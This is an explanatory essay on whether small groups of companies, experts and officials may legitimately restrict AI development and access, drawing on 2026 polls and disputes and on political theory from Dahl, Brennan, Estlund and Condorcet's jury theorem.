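# Public trust and the legitimacy of elite control over AI development

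## What is restricted, who decides, and why their right to decide is disputed

A handful of companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Their executives and researchers, along with a few government officials, decide which systems get built, who may use them and how soon the next ones follow. Their right to decide for everyone else became a political dispute in the United States during 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC in which 64% of American adults said that AI is developing "too fast" and 8% said that it is developing too slowly. A truck driver in Minnesota told the reporters that he could do nothing to control where the technology goes. Other Americans complain of too much control. The Dossier's *AI Is for All Americans, Not Just the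 Gatekeepers*, an essay in a partisan newsletter, criticises a "small, credentialed priesthood" that it says has made itself the judge of what everyone else may use.

Both complaints are about a few people deciding for many, but the truck driver is worried about what companies build, while the newsletter is mostly about who gets to use it.

### Limits on users and limits on builders

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser quoted in Willison (2026), estimates that a new model falls behind the frontier only a few months after its release. Developers train a model by adjusting an enormous set of numbers (the parameters, or weights) until the model performs well. Pre-training, the longest and most expensive stage, gives the model its basic abilities.

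Anyone who has a model's weights can run and alter it. A company that keeps the weights private and sells access as a service, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, can refuse requests, watch for misuse and cut off customers. The developer of an *open-weight model* publishes the weights for anyone to download. The industry often calls this "open source", as *Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto on AI* (Griffin and Wagner, 2026) explains, although some people reserve that term for models whose training data and code are also published. A developer cannot recall published weights, and anyone with the skill can remove the safeguards. *Tiered access* is a compromise in which vetted users get a more capable or less filtered version than the general public.

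An *access restriction* limits who may use a model or what it will do for them. For example, Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* discusses a Wall Street Journal report that the White House asked Anthropic not to further widen access to Mythos, a frontier model with strong hacking abilities. Officials seem to have worried that Mythos would get into the wrong hands, and that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve more customers as well as the government. Only the first worry requires someone to judge which organisations can be trusted with Mythos.

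A *development restriction* limits what companies may build or how fast, and a company can impose one on itself. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pre-training its next model until at least January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). He also promised that, on a trial basis, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research on making later models more capable. The company wanted stronger safeguards and a model better aligned with human values, and it moved dozens of engineers from expanding capabilities to safety, monitoring and compliance, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay. Smaller-scale research continued.

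The charge of distrusting ordinary people is much weaker against a delay in pre-training. The delay takes away nothing that anyone already uses, and a hospital, a student and a fraudster all wait equally long for a model that does not yet exist. The doubt behind it is about the developer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, takes that doubt further and calls even the standards Anthropic aims at "woefully inadequate". A critic can fairly object that the public loses some weeks of benefits without having agreed to the delay, but this gives no reason to think that Anthropic holds a low opinion of the public.

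Some rules are hard to classify as limits on either development or access. A ban on publishing weights formally applies to the developer, but its purpose is to stop other people from downloading the model, so it belongs with the access restrictions. Licensing is harder to classify because it does both. If a government let only licensed companies train frontier models, it would be limiting development, but the staff of those companies would have the full model while everyone else got a filtered service. This unequal access is the core of the objection in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023). A pause that applied equally to every developer would not give a select group this privilege.

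### Who decides at present

Companies make most of the decisions. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026), in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, name Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as the dominant builders. These three increasingly compete with the firms that pay to build products on their models, which gives them reasons to limit access that have nothing to do with safety. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, recounts that Anthropic drew criticism in mid-2026 for a policy that could quietly worsen its model's answers when a user appeared to be training a rival system, and that it reversed the policy after researchers protested. This access restriction affected skilled engineers, so contempt for ordinary users is a poor explanation for it.

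The US government has claimed a growing share of decisions about access. It placed export controls on Anthropic's frontier models in June 2026 and had lifted them by early July. Fried, writing for the Hudson Institute, a think tank in Washington, treats the episode as part of a contest between states and private laboratories over who sets the rules for access. Ball objected that investors are paying for data centres on the assumption that the whole world can buy the product, and that sales to a hundred or so approved companies would not repay them. Neither the company policy nor the export controls gave the public any formal part in the decision.

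### Restriction without trust, development without consent

Critics of access restrictions argue that AI is a general-purpose tool that most people will put to good use. When a company judges its model too dangerous for the public but keeps using it and shares it with partners it chooses, they say, it treats insiders as fit to hold the power and everyone else as unfit, though nobody has tested the insiders. Jeffries puts this most bluntly in *It's Time to Fight for Open Source Again*, where he sarcastically paraphrases his opponents as telling the reader that they are "too stupid to be trusted with powerful models". Zuckerberg, in *The Future is for Everyone*, rejects the idea that a small set of experts should decide what is best for humanity. Konwinski is more measured. He accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or build biological weapons, and he does not think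 the leaders of the laboratories are acting in bad faith. But he argues that researchers find errors by checking one another's work openly, so closing the frontier to most of them makes it less safe as well as less fair.

The opposing accusation is that AI companies are building a dangerous technology without the public's consent. The heads of the leading companies say their work could cause mass unemployment or even human extinction, yet they continue it. Vox's *AI that’s smarter than humans?* (2023) argued that a handful of chief executives have decided for everyone else that artificial general intelligence (AGI, which Vox uses to mean a system smarter than humans) should exist. People who never open a chatbot bear the risk along with those who use one daily. They cannot opt out, and no electorate has voted on whether to build AGI. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University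 of London, told Vox that power is already so concentrated that the public has no way to propose leaving AGI unbuilt. *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* (2026), published by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, adds that private firms now make decisions of constitutional importance in private, and that good intentions do not make such rule any less authoritarian. Critics therefore want the public to consent before such systems are built. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, for instance, calls for a ban on building superintelligence until, among other conditions, the public strongly supports going ahead.

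A person can consistently believe both accusations, that companies should not build a certain system without public agreement and that, once they have built it, they should not reserve it for their friends. Konwinski and the Bulletin's contributor would probably agree about a good deal, since both object to a few firms holding so much power.

The sharper conflict is over risk. Jeffries compares AI to driving. He writes that Americans have about a 1 in 93 lifetime chance of dying in a car accident and still drive, because a free society lets people take risks for themselves. The comparison supports his case as long as the people who take the risk are the ones who bear it. If a model helps someone release a pathogen, the victims include people who never chose that risk, and the appeal to free choice then works against him. Much of the dispute therefore depends on how much of the harm from AI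 would fall on people who had no say in using it, a factual question that neither side has settled.

### Legitimacy, trust and the word "elite"

*Legitimacy* here means the right to make a decision that binds others. It differs from acceptance, since people may put up with a ruler who has no right to rule, or resent a court that has the right to judge them. *Perceived legitimacy* is the belief that a decision-maker has that right. Surveys can measure this belief, but not whether the decision-maker actually has the right.

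Political scientists trace the right to decide to three sources, and the disputes of 2026 include an example of each. *Input legitimacy* comes from who took part. Konwinski appeals to it when he says that Anthropic's mistake with its withdrawn policy was to assume "the decision was theirs to make", whatever the decision's merits. *Throughput legitimacy* comes from how fairly and openly the decision was made. Evans (2026), a technology analyst, found it missing from the export controls on Anthropic. He took the security concerns seriously but saw no due process and nothing that anyone could repeat in the next case. *Output legitimacy* comes from how good the result is. Amodei claims that the right choices by developers can make the risks of AI "very small", which, if true, would support an output case for leaving much of the work to careful companies. Mowshowitz also argues about results when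 he replies that those companies are not nearly careful enough.

*Trust* is a willingness to rely on someone, while *trustworthiness* is a quality of the person or institution being relied on. People can trust a firm that is about to fail them or distrust an agency that does its job well. Trustworthiness can also decline while trust remains. Jeffries observes that the people in an organisation retire, quit or lose their jobs, so a body that deserved trust when it began may not deserve it later. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, describe such a decline at both laboratories. They write that the founders of each claimed that they, unlike Google or Meta, could be relied on to develop AI for humanity, but that market incentives then came to drive these laboratories too. Trustworthiness is also not enough for legitimacy,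 since even a skilled and honest surgeon has no right to operate on a patient who has not agreed.

"Elite" is the most confusing of these words because writers use it for different people. Broadly, it means anyone with unusual influence over a decision. Researchers who compare elites with the public need a more specific definition, and may mean AI experts, public officials, company executives, or simply people with degrees and high incomes. The Dossier uses the word more narrowly and with more hostility, for a set of West Coast ideologues with ties to effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long been interested in AI risk). On this account, the elite fears AI more than the public does. After reading an American poll in 2023, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark described the opposite gap between elite and popular opinion, in which "normal people are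 much more cautious", as Vox reported. Both descriptions can be accurate if they refer to different elites. The word also applies to some people who use it as a criticism, such as Zuckerberg, who runs Meta and has more influence over AI than almost any of the experts he warns against.

### Three questions and the evidence for each

Only indirect evidence can indicate whether restrictions express distrust of ordinary people, because no one can observe motives directly. This evidence includes the reasons companies and officials gave at the time and the design of the rules: whom they exclude, whether outsiders can apply for access, and whether the restrictions end when the danger passes. Comparisons of elite and public opinion also help. If ordinary people want the same limits or stricter ones, it is harder to argue that an elite imposed them out of contempt, although the people who wrote the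 rules may still have felt it.

Opinion polls are good at showing the general direction of public feeling about AI but weaker at showing what people would give up. Most Americans want AI to slow down but very few want it to stop, partly because they want to stay ahead of China, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). Voters divide almost evenly among the tech industry, the states and Congress when asked who should oversee AI, according to Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*. Survey experiments reveal more about these trade-offs by making people choose. In a *conjoint experiment*, respondents pick between proposals whose features the researchers vary at random, which shows how much each feature matters to them. A *citizens' assembly* brings together residents chosen by lot, who hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. By design, its members end up better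 informed than their neighbours, so their conclusions may not match what the wider public thinks.

Surveys cannot settle who has the right to halt or steer a powerful technology, because a majority can be wrong about who holds that right. The question belongs to political theory, especially the old debate over *technocratic rule* (also called guardianship), meaning rule by people chosen for their expertise rather than by election. Facts still matter, because the theories rest on claims that may be false, such as that experts agree with one another or that ordinary people cannot follow the issues. The history of earlier technologies shows which bodies managed to halt or redirect one and what they lost by doing so. The decisions of 2026 show who exercised power over AI, but not who was entitled to it.

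## Political theory on when experts may decide for everyone

The case for technocratic rule is at least as old as Plato, and a modern version of it fits into four lines:

1. Some answers to political questions are better than others.
2. A small group of people knows the better answers, or is much more likely to find them.
3. When the stakes are high, the people who know best should decide.
4. So the small group should decide for everyone.

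This argument seems to fit AI well. Few people can tell whether a new model could help someone build a weapon, and a mistake could kill people who have never heard of the model. As *Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012) explains, many democrats respond by denying that political questions have true answers, while others deny that only a few people know them. Both replies look weak when applied to what a model can do, because that question has an answer and specialists know more about it than most voters. The more promising replies dispute that knowing more gives someone the right to decide for others.

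### Dahl on nuclear guardians

In *Controlling Nuclear Weapons: Democracy versus Guardianship* (1985), the Yale political scientist Robert Dahl considered who should control nuclear weapons, a hard case for democracy because few people understand them and they could destroy much of civilisation. In *Las armas nucleares* (1985), a lecture drawn from the book, he argued that a true guardian needs moral understanding, technical knowledge and the will to serve the public good.

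Nuclear experts had at least some of the technical knowledge they needed, but many of their choices were moral. May a country threaten a war that it would be wrong to fight? If Soviet missiles had already destroyed American cities, would firing back achieve anything except revenge? Dahl saw no reason to think that the few officials who set nuclear policy were better than anyone else at answering such questions. He suspected that their training could even dull their moral sense.

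Dahl argued that some choices have no expert answer. He imagined two nuclear strategies. The first has a substantial chance of preventing nuclear war indefinitely, but if war came, it would kill virtually every American. The second makes war much more likely, but a war would kill perhaps a quarter of the population. A physicist can help estimate the probabilities, but physics cannot show which gamble to take. Dahl also cited an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes to fight a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One programme would certainly save 200 of them, and the other had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Most people chose the certain 200. When the researchers reworded the options without changing their logical meaning, most people chose the gamble,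 and sophisticated respondents changed their minds as often as naive ones.

Experts also made mistakes within their own field. The United States put several independently aimed warheads on each missile, although critics warned that the Soviet Union would do the same, which it did. The Pentagon later suggested that both sides return to single warheads. As late as 1982, the warning centre of the North American air defence command had no reliable emergency power supply. However, voters might have made mistakes in these cases too.

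Dahl's moral argument is stronger. For AI, it suggests that specialists should estimate how likely a model is to help someone make a pathogen, and that elected representatives should decide how much risk to accept. This division of labour is imperfect because representatives depend on the specialists' estimate, so the specialists can greatly affect the decision. Dahl himself stressed that the moral and factual questions are hard to separate. He concluded that technocrats should be governed rather than govern, which still leaves them a good deal of influence.

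Dahl also distinguished delegating authority from giving it up. Citizens of a democracy regularly delegate decisions to officials and can take the power back. Under guardianship they could recover it only by revolution, and Dahl knew of no regime that had found a satisfactory way to choose its guardians, train them and remove the bad ones. By this test, a legislature that leaves release decisions to AI companies has only delegated them, as long as it could still pass and enforce a law taking them back. A company that built a system no legislature could later control would have taken those decisions away permanently, whatever its intentions.

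### Brennan on incompetent voters

In *Against Democracy* (2016), Georgetown University philosopher Jason Brennan cites the failings of voters to argue for *epistocracy*, or rule by people who know more. Citizens have little reason to study the issues because a single vote almost never changes the result of an election. Some, whom Brennan calls hobbits, know next to nothing about politics. Others, whom he calls hooligans, know a little but treat it as a contest between tribes. Georgetown University's summary of the book compares the right to competent government with a defendant's right to a fair trial. Under Brennan's underlying principle, quoted in Mises Wire, a high-stakes political decision is presumed to be unjust and to have no authority if people make it incompetently.

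The Cato Institute describes forms of epistocracy milder than rule by experts alone, such as requiring people to pass an exam before they can vote, giving extra votes to those who pass, or letting a council of knowledgeable people veto democratic decisions. The veto council is the closest to what some people want for AI, since it could block a dangerous project without running the rest of the government.

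A review of *Against Democracy* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews argues that Brennan infers too much from the survey questions voters cannot answer. Most people know little about how their bodies or cars work, so they rely on doctors and mechanics. Voters likewise rely on informed friends, newspapers and parties, and on other people to warn them when one of these sources is unreliable. The reviewer adds that democracies prevent famines and protect human rights far better than other governments do, which would be surprising if the ignorant and biased voters Brennan describes were really in charge.

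Brennan says that nobody has tried epistocracy. The reviewer disagrees, pointing to the Soviet Union, whose rulers claimed to know the people's true interests, and to nineteenth-century Europe, where educated property owners could vote and workers could not. Neither is a good test of Brennan's proposal, because the Soviet Communist Party did not select its leaders with a neutral exam and, as the reviewer admits, nineteenth-century Europe was poorer for other reasons as well. The historical record also concerns whole societies over decades, and a country can be well governed overall but regulate a new technology badly.

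The reviewer's point about who would lose power is harder to answer. Poorer citizens tend to know less about politics, partly because people in well-paid jobs learn a lot about it through their work. A knowledge test would therefore take votes mainly from people who already have little influence, making their interests easier to neglect.

Brennan's principle is also hard to use in defence of the present control of AI. It requires competence from whoever makes a high-stakes decision, and no public body examined the executives of AI companies before they began making such decisions. Under the principle, voters' ignorance would not by itself give these executives the right to decide.

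### Estlund on why knowing better is not enough

David Estlund, a philosopher at Brown University, concedes more to experts than Dahl does. In *Democratic Authority* (Estlund, 2007), he accepts that political questions have better and worse answers and that some people know the answers better than others. But he denies that this gives them any right to rule, and asks the would-be ruler, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He calls it the *expert/boss fallacy* to infer that people have a right to rule because they know better.

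Estlund illustrates the fallacy with religion. If one religion were true and knowledge conferred a right to rule, its followers would be entitled to rule everyone else, including people who sincerely but mistakenly doubt it. Few people would accept this, even if they think their own religion is the true one. In Estlund's view, a justification for coercing people must be acceptable to every *qualified* point of view. A reasonable doubt about whether the supposed experts really are experts can therefore block a justification, even if the doubt is mistaken, while a racist's wish to dominate others cannot, because it is not qualified.

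Estlund still thinks good results matter. If democracy were valuable only because it is fair, a coin toss would do just as well, since it treats everyone equally by giving no one any influence. He compares democracy with a jury trial. A jailer must not free a convict just because he privately disagrees with the verdict. The verdict binds him because trials tend to get things right, and within limits it binds him even when the jury was wrong. Estlund argues that laws bind citizens for the same reason. Democracy has to be better than chance and the best of the methods that all qualified points of view can accept, but it does not have to be the most accurate method.

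The economist Bryan Caplan objected in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) that "because I know best", if true, is a much better answer to Estlund's question than "because there are more of us". He also thought that the acceptability test came close to assuming democracy in order to defend it. This objection has some force, because the test depends heavily on which views count as qualified, and Estlund deliberately leaves the details open. Brennan answered the charge of fallacy more directly, in a passage that Caplan quotes in *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*. Only people who think expertise is a sufficient reason to hold power commit the fallacy, whereas Brennan claims that incompetence disqualifies people from holding it. His reply works, but he still needs an argument for giving power to anyone in particular.

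Another objection to expert rule does not depend on Estlund's test. According to *Authority and Expertise*, people should obey an expert only if doing so corrects their own unreliability, which it does not if they would be just as unreliable at obeying the right expert. People who cannot judge how dangerous an AI model is may also be unable to judge which laboratory to believe. Fabienne Peter adds in *Political Authority and Expertise* that political decisions often involve complex issues on which nobody has sufficiently robust expertise. The future effects of AI are a plausible example, although the results of a particular safety test are not.

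### When a majority knows more than its members

The French mathematician Condorcet proved in 1785 that a crowd of mediocre judges can be a very good judge. His *jury theorem* applies to a choice between two options, one of which is correct. Suppose that there is an odd number *n* of voters, that each is right with probability *p*, and that their errors are independent. The probability that the majority is right is then

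P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = (n + 1)/2 to k = n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick *k* voters out of *n*. The formula adds up the chances of every result in which more than half the voters are right.

If 101 voters are each right 55% of the time, on average between 55 and 56 of them will be right, and the actual number will usually fall within about five of that. The majority is wrong only if 50 or fewer voters are right, so it is right about 84% of the time. With 1,001 such voters, it is right more than 99.9% of the time. But the theorem applies just as strongly in reverse. If each of the 101 voters is right only 45% of the time, the majority is right about 16% of the time, and adding more voters makes it less likely to be right.

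Estlund doubts that the theorem can support democracy. Political choices often involve more than two options, and widespread prejudice can easily make people less accurate than a coin flip. He also notes that voters must be meaningfully better than chance. But he describes 1,000 voters who are each right 51% of the time as almost certain to reach the right answer together, when the probability is about 73%. Reaching 98% takes roughly 10,000 such voters.

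Independence is even harder to achieve, because voters read the same newspapers and watch the same videos. Suppose some of the 101 voters adopt the opinion of one commentator, who is also right 55% of the time, while the rest judge independently.

| Voters who copy the commentator | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 84% |
| 10 | about 75% |
| 20 | about 59% |
| 40 | about 55% |

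Each voter is as accurate as before, but when the commentator is wrong, all the copied votes are wrong at once. With 20 copiers, the majority can then be right only if at least 51 of the 81 other voters are, which happens about 9% of the time. With 40 copiers, the other voters hardly matter, and the electorate is no more accurate than one person. Copying can help if the source is good. A crowd that follows a commentator who is right 90% of the time will also be right 90% of the time, though all of that accuracy comes from the commentator.

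The same arithmetic applies to experts. Five independent experts who are each right 70% of the time will produce a correct majority about 84% of the time, the same as the 101 ordinary voters. If all five rely on the same flawed test of an AI model, the panel is no more reliable than that test. Even a citizens' assembly gives up some independence by having all its members hear the same witnesses, in the hope that each will judge better. The theorem therefore supports neither the public nor the specialists until someone establishes how accurate each group is and how much its members' errors overlap, which nobody has done for most questions about AI.

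### One halted training run, judged three ways

Input, throughput and output legitimacy can conflict on a single decision. Fritz Scharpf, a German scholar best known for his work on the European Union, distinguished input legitimacy, which he called government by the people, from output legitimacy, which he called government for the people. Vivien Schmidt later added throughput legitimacy for the process in between.

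Imagine that a national AI agency orders a company to halt a training run for six months because tests on the half-trained model suggest that it can break into computer networks without human help. The agency's director decides this in two days, with five technical advisers.

There was little input, since only six people took part. If an elected legislature had passed a law allowing the agency to halt training runs, the director would be using power that voters had delegated and could withdraw. Without such a law, the director has little claim to speak for the public. Even with one, people abroad would have had no vote for the legislature, although a model that attacks computer networks could harm them just as badly.

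Throughput depends on how the agency behaved during the two days. The agency would do well if it had announced in advance which test results would lead to a halt, showed the company the evidence, listened to its reply and published its reasons. It would do badly if one of the advisers owned shares in a rival or if another company with the same test results had received no order. Schmidt argued that good procedure does little to make up for poor participation or poor results, but corruption and secrecy can ruin an otherwise sound decision.

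Output legitimacy here depends on whether the halt made people better off. This may never become clear, because if no attack follows, either the halt worked or the model was harmless all along. The halt could also backfire by letting a less careful company overtake the first one. The results arrive months or years later, but the director needs the right to decide now. At that point, a claim to output legitimacy can rest only on a forecast and the agency's track record, which a new agency doesn't have.

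Suppose instead that the country held a referendum and 60% voted to halt the run after a campaign full of false claims about the tests. Input legitimacy would be far stronger and throughput legitimacy much worse, while output legitimacy might be the same. No formula converts one kind of legitimacy into another, so people who agree on these facts can still disagree about whether the referendum was an improvement.

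If the company had halted the run on its own initiative, it would have given no orders to anyone outside it. Its customers and investors would have lost something, but a firm does not normally need a public mandate to decide not to build a product. Continuing the run is harder to defend as a private choice, because it could expose outsiders to a danger they never accepted.

### Risk without consent

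The argument from consent is that developers wrong people by building a sufficiently dangerous AI system, even if the system never harms anyone. Exposing people to a serious danger normally requires their consent. Such a system exposes everyone, and the developers have not asked everyone for permission.

Taken literally, the argument forbids nearly everything, since driving to work, flying an aeroplane over a town and running a chemical plant all put people at some risk without their consent. If each of these activities needed unanimous consent, one refusal would be enough to stop it. Estlund similarly argues that a unanimity rule in voting gives too much power to unreasonable obstruction and protects the status quo whether or not it is just.

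Supporters of the argument can narrow it. Most people who face a risk from traffic also travel by road, so they share in the benefits and impose about as much risk as they bear. A single driver can also kill only a small number of people. The risks of frontier AI could be much larger and less evenly matched with the benefits. But even a farmer who never uses AI might live longer because of a medicine AI helped discover, so supporters of the narrower argument still have to estimate who gains and who loses.

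A developer might reply that reasonable people would consent if asked, but Estlund's idea of *normative consent* does not justify exposing them to a risk of death. Estlund argues that if it would be morally wrong for you to refuse someone's authority, your refusal has no effect and you are under that authority anyway. He applies this only to authority, meaning the power to put people under an obligation, and not to interference with their bodies or property. If you wrongly refuse to lend a neighbour your car, he still may not take it. Imposing a risk of death is much more like taking the car than like giving an order.

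Societies let a legislature decide which ordinary risks are acceptable, set speed limits and safety standards, and make people pay for the damage they cause. Dissenters can still lose the vote, but legislators must answer to them at the next election. On this view, the real complaint against AI developers is that no accountable public body approved the risk. Requiring such approval is far more practical than requiring universal consent, but it is also a weaker demand, because it would let a majority accept a danger on behalf of a minority that rejects it.

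Halting AI also imposes losses on people who never agreed to them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a delayed model would have led to a drug that saves 100,000 lives a year. A six-month halt would then result in 50,000 deaths that the drug would have prevented. If the halt also lowered the chance of a disaster that kills all eight billion people by one in 100,000, it would save 80,000 lives on average, more than the delay lost. If it lowered the chance by only one in a million, it would save 8,000 and do more harm than good. Nobody can measure the probability of an unprecedented disaster precisely enough to tell these cases apart. Even if someone could, people might reasonably disagree about whether a small chance of extinction should count for more than its average death toll.

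Physicists faced a version of this problem when some people feared that a new particle collider might destroy the Earth. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* responds to the objection that a limit on catastrophic risk ignores an experiment's benefits. It accepts that no risk is worth taking without some benefit, but argues that a risk as high as one published upper bound would have been unacceptable even given the collider's benefits. It also admits that stricter limits might delay or prevent some interesting experiments. But delaying a physics result does much less harm than delaying a cure, so AI developers have a stronger case for going ahead than the physicists did.

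A halt can be reversed and extinction cannot, as defenders of a halt sometimes point out, but patients who die waiting for it to end cannot be brought back. A better defence is that people usually have a stronger claim against being harmed than against going without help, and a company that declines to build a model does not cause patients' diseases. This defence works best when the company halts voluntarily. A government that forbids a willing company to develop a cure is keeping help from patients, which is closer to causing harm. Neither building nor halting has everyone's consent, so consent alone cannot settle which to do, and the dispute is still over who should be allowed to weigh the risks.

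### What "democratising AI" means

Many people answer that the public should, and they call for the "democratisation" of AI. But the word has several meanings, and some of them conflict. Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023), in *Democratising AI*, distinguish four:

- *use*, which means making AI tools available to more people;
- *development*, which means helping more people to build and modify AI;
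- *profits*, which means sharing out the wealth that AI companies make;
- *governance*, which means giving the people whom AI affects more influence over decisions about it.

Giving more people the ability to use and develop AI can clash with democratic governance of it. If the public decides that a model is too dangerous for general release, democratic governance requires restricting its use. Seger and colleagues give the example of an AI tool for discovering drugs. Few people besides pharmaceutical researchers would gain much from using it, but it could also be used to design chemical weapons. Limiting the tool to vetted researchers and making the resulting medicines widely available could still spread its benefits.

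Seger and colleagues argue that governance takes precedence over the other three meanings of AI democratisation, because wider access is good only if it suits the interests and values of the people it affects. In their view, a speaker who just means "available to everyone" should say "broad accessibility". Emad Mostaque, then chief executive of Stability AI, defended publishing his company's image model as a way to keep powerful technology out of the hands of a single unelected body. His company made that decision itself, and Seger and colleagues observe that he was explaining why control should be dispersed, not who should make such a high-stakes decision.

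*Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research* (2024) supports their complaint about loose language. The researchers looked at papers on machine learning and language technology that describe their work as democratising something. The main goal was to widen access and use, especially for non-experts, but 59% of the papers did not explain how the democratising would happen and 75% did not give its purpose. A single researcher did this part of the coding, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

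Supporters of open models could make a better reply than Mostaque's by arguing that wide access is itself a safeguard against the abuse of power, so a majority might be unwise to vote it away, just as it would be unwise to vote away a free press. Seger and colleagues define legitimacy as "a state of acceptance that the decision-making process was fair and well-considered". This is perceived legitimacy, which a company could achieve with good publicity. Their argument is sounder if it rests on the fairness of the process itself.

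In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023), Johannes Himmelreich, a philosopher at Syracuse University, opposes calls for more people to take part directly in more decisions about AI. He argues that such participation is expensive and can duplicate the work of existing democratic institutions. He would prefer to make the agencies and officials who carry out public decisions more democratic. His objection is strongest against consulting the public on every design choice, and weaker where no agency has the power to act, as has been the case for much of frontier AI. In *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024), Ovadya, Redman and colleagues partly answer the objection by arguing that democratic processes are most valuable for decisions that affect all of society. They also propose a scale of "democracy levels" so that an organisation can move towards democratic control in stages and outsiders can judge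 its progress.

Companies have begun to run such processes themselves. Seger and colleagues mention that Meta put some of its policy questions to groups chosen to represent the wider population. In *The democratization of global AI governance and the role of tech companies* (2022), the political theorists Eva Erman and Markus Furendal accept that companies can make decisions more transparent and accountable, but argue that they lack the kind of authority needed to make global governance democratic. Dahl's distinction helps to explain why. When a company runs the process, it delegates its power to the public and can take it back, whereas in a democracy the public does the delegating. A company could partly address this by legally binding itself to accept the result.

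National governments have authority over only some of the people affected by their decisions about AI. *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box* argues that no single state can govern nuclear weapons democratically, because the weapons could kill people all over the world who have no vote in that state. The argument applies equally to an AI system that could cause a global catastrophe. But no world electorate exists, and waiting for one would leave today's companies and governments in charge.

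### Who speaks for humanity about extinction

The experts who warn of such catastrophes are themselves a small group. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp criticised them and called for a more diverse field and more democratic policy advice. They objected to what they call the techno-utopian approach to existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential. This approach combines the hope that technology will transform human beings, the view that we should create as much happiness as possible, and the belief that the far future matters most. In the revised version, Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue that few people hold all three views and that it is dangerous to let a tiny minority decide which risks everyone should take.

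Some of Cremer and Kemp's evidence for this narrowness is indirect. They cite a 2007 survey in which 90% of 760 members of a transhumanist association were men, and another in which under a quarter of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the family of moral theories that includes utilitarianism. Neither survey sampled existential risk researchers or the general public, and Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that nobody knows how many people would accept the approach. Their evidence about money and location is more direct. Most existential risk researchers work in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, and in the 2021 version Cremer and Kemp counted $196 million in grants for AI risk work from a single foundation, Open Philanthropy. Under the jury theorem, this is a concern even if every researcher is honest and able, because people who share teachers, colleagues and a funder are likely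 to share mistakes.

Cremer and Kemp criticize this elite, but they still want moratoriums on AI to be an option. Under the definitions they attack, a future in which people live well for a billion years but technology stops advancing counts as an existential catastrophe. They argue that this way of thinking pushes experts towards building advanced AI carefully instead of considering a delay or a ban. They also distrust governments that claim sweeping powers in an emergency. The danger of sudden nuclear war, for example, led the United States to let the president alone order a nuclear attack. They would therefore also worry if officials halted AI by secret decree.

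Defenders of the field reply that researchers can be right without being representative, which Cremer and Kemp accept. The defenders add that different groups can usefully specialise in different problems, and that attention to future generations includes people whom every present electorate leaves out. Democracy is limited in that the unborn cannot vote, but this does not show who may vote for them, and anyone who claims to know what they would want still has to answer Estlund's question. The case for specialisation is convincing when scholars study a neglected danger with private money. It is weaker when they advise governments, as Cremer and Kemp show some doing in Britain and at the United Nations, because the resulting policies also bind people who do not share their view of the future.

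## Does limiting access to AI imply distrust of ordinary people?

Governments can ignore researchers who warn them about extinction, but a company that withholds its best model from the public has already limited access. Critics treat that decision as evidence of what the company thinks of the public. Howard, Zuckerberg and Konwinski have published the strongest versions of this criticism. All three stand to gain from wider access, and the laboratories they criticise often profit from keeping their models closed.

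### The case against gatekeepers

Howard co-founded fast.ai, which teaches people to train their own models, so strict licensing would have hurt his students. His essay began as a critical review of a 2023 white paper that proposed safety standards, and possibly licences, for developers of the most capable models. Howard argues that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose tool will do no harm, just as no manufacturer could build a computer that cannot send a blackmail threat. Ruling out misuse would therefore mean giving the public only a filtered service. Insiders could still study the full model, retrain it and use it to build a better one, so their lead would grow. He expects organisations without such a model to try to train or steal one, and people who want power to seek jobs at the organisations that have one.

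Howard connects this distrust to "elite panic", sociologists' term for elites' tendency to assume that ordinary people will behave badly in a disaster and need controlling. He replies that "most people are not Bad Guys", and that a whole society with powerful tools would notice and counter threats better than a handful of employees. He would regulate risky uses of AI instead of the models, make companies disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure, and secure dangerous equipment such as DNA printers.

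If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, Zuckerberg says, that person could win cases they deserved to lose. But if everyone had one, he argues, the courts would be fairer than they are today, when one side can often afford much better representation. Likewise, he reasons that one person with superhuman hacking skills could break into almost anything, but if everyone had them, people would use them to repair their systems. On this view, safety comes from a balance of power between competing people and institutions, and no single holder of the technology, however good, can replace it. In Axios' *Zuckerberg*, he says that centralisation worries him more than any specific risk that others discuss.

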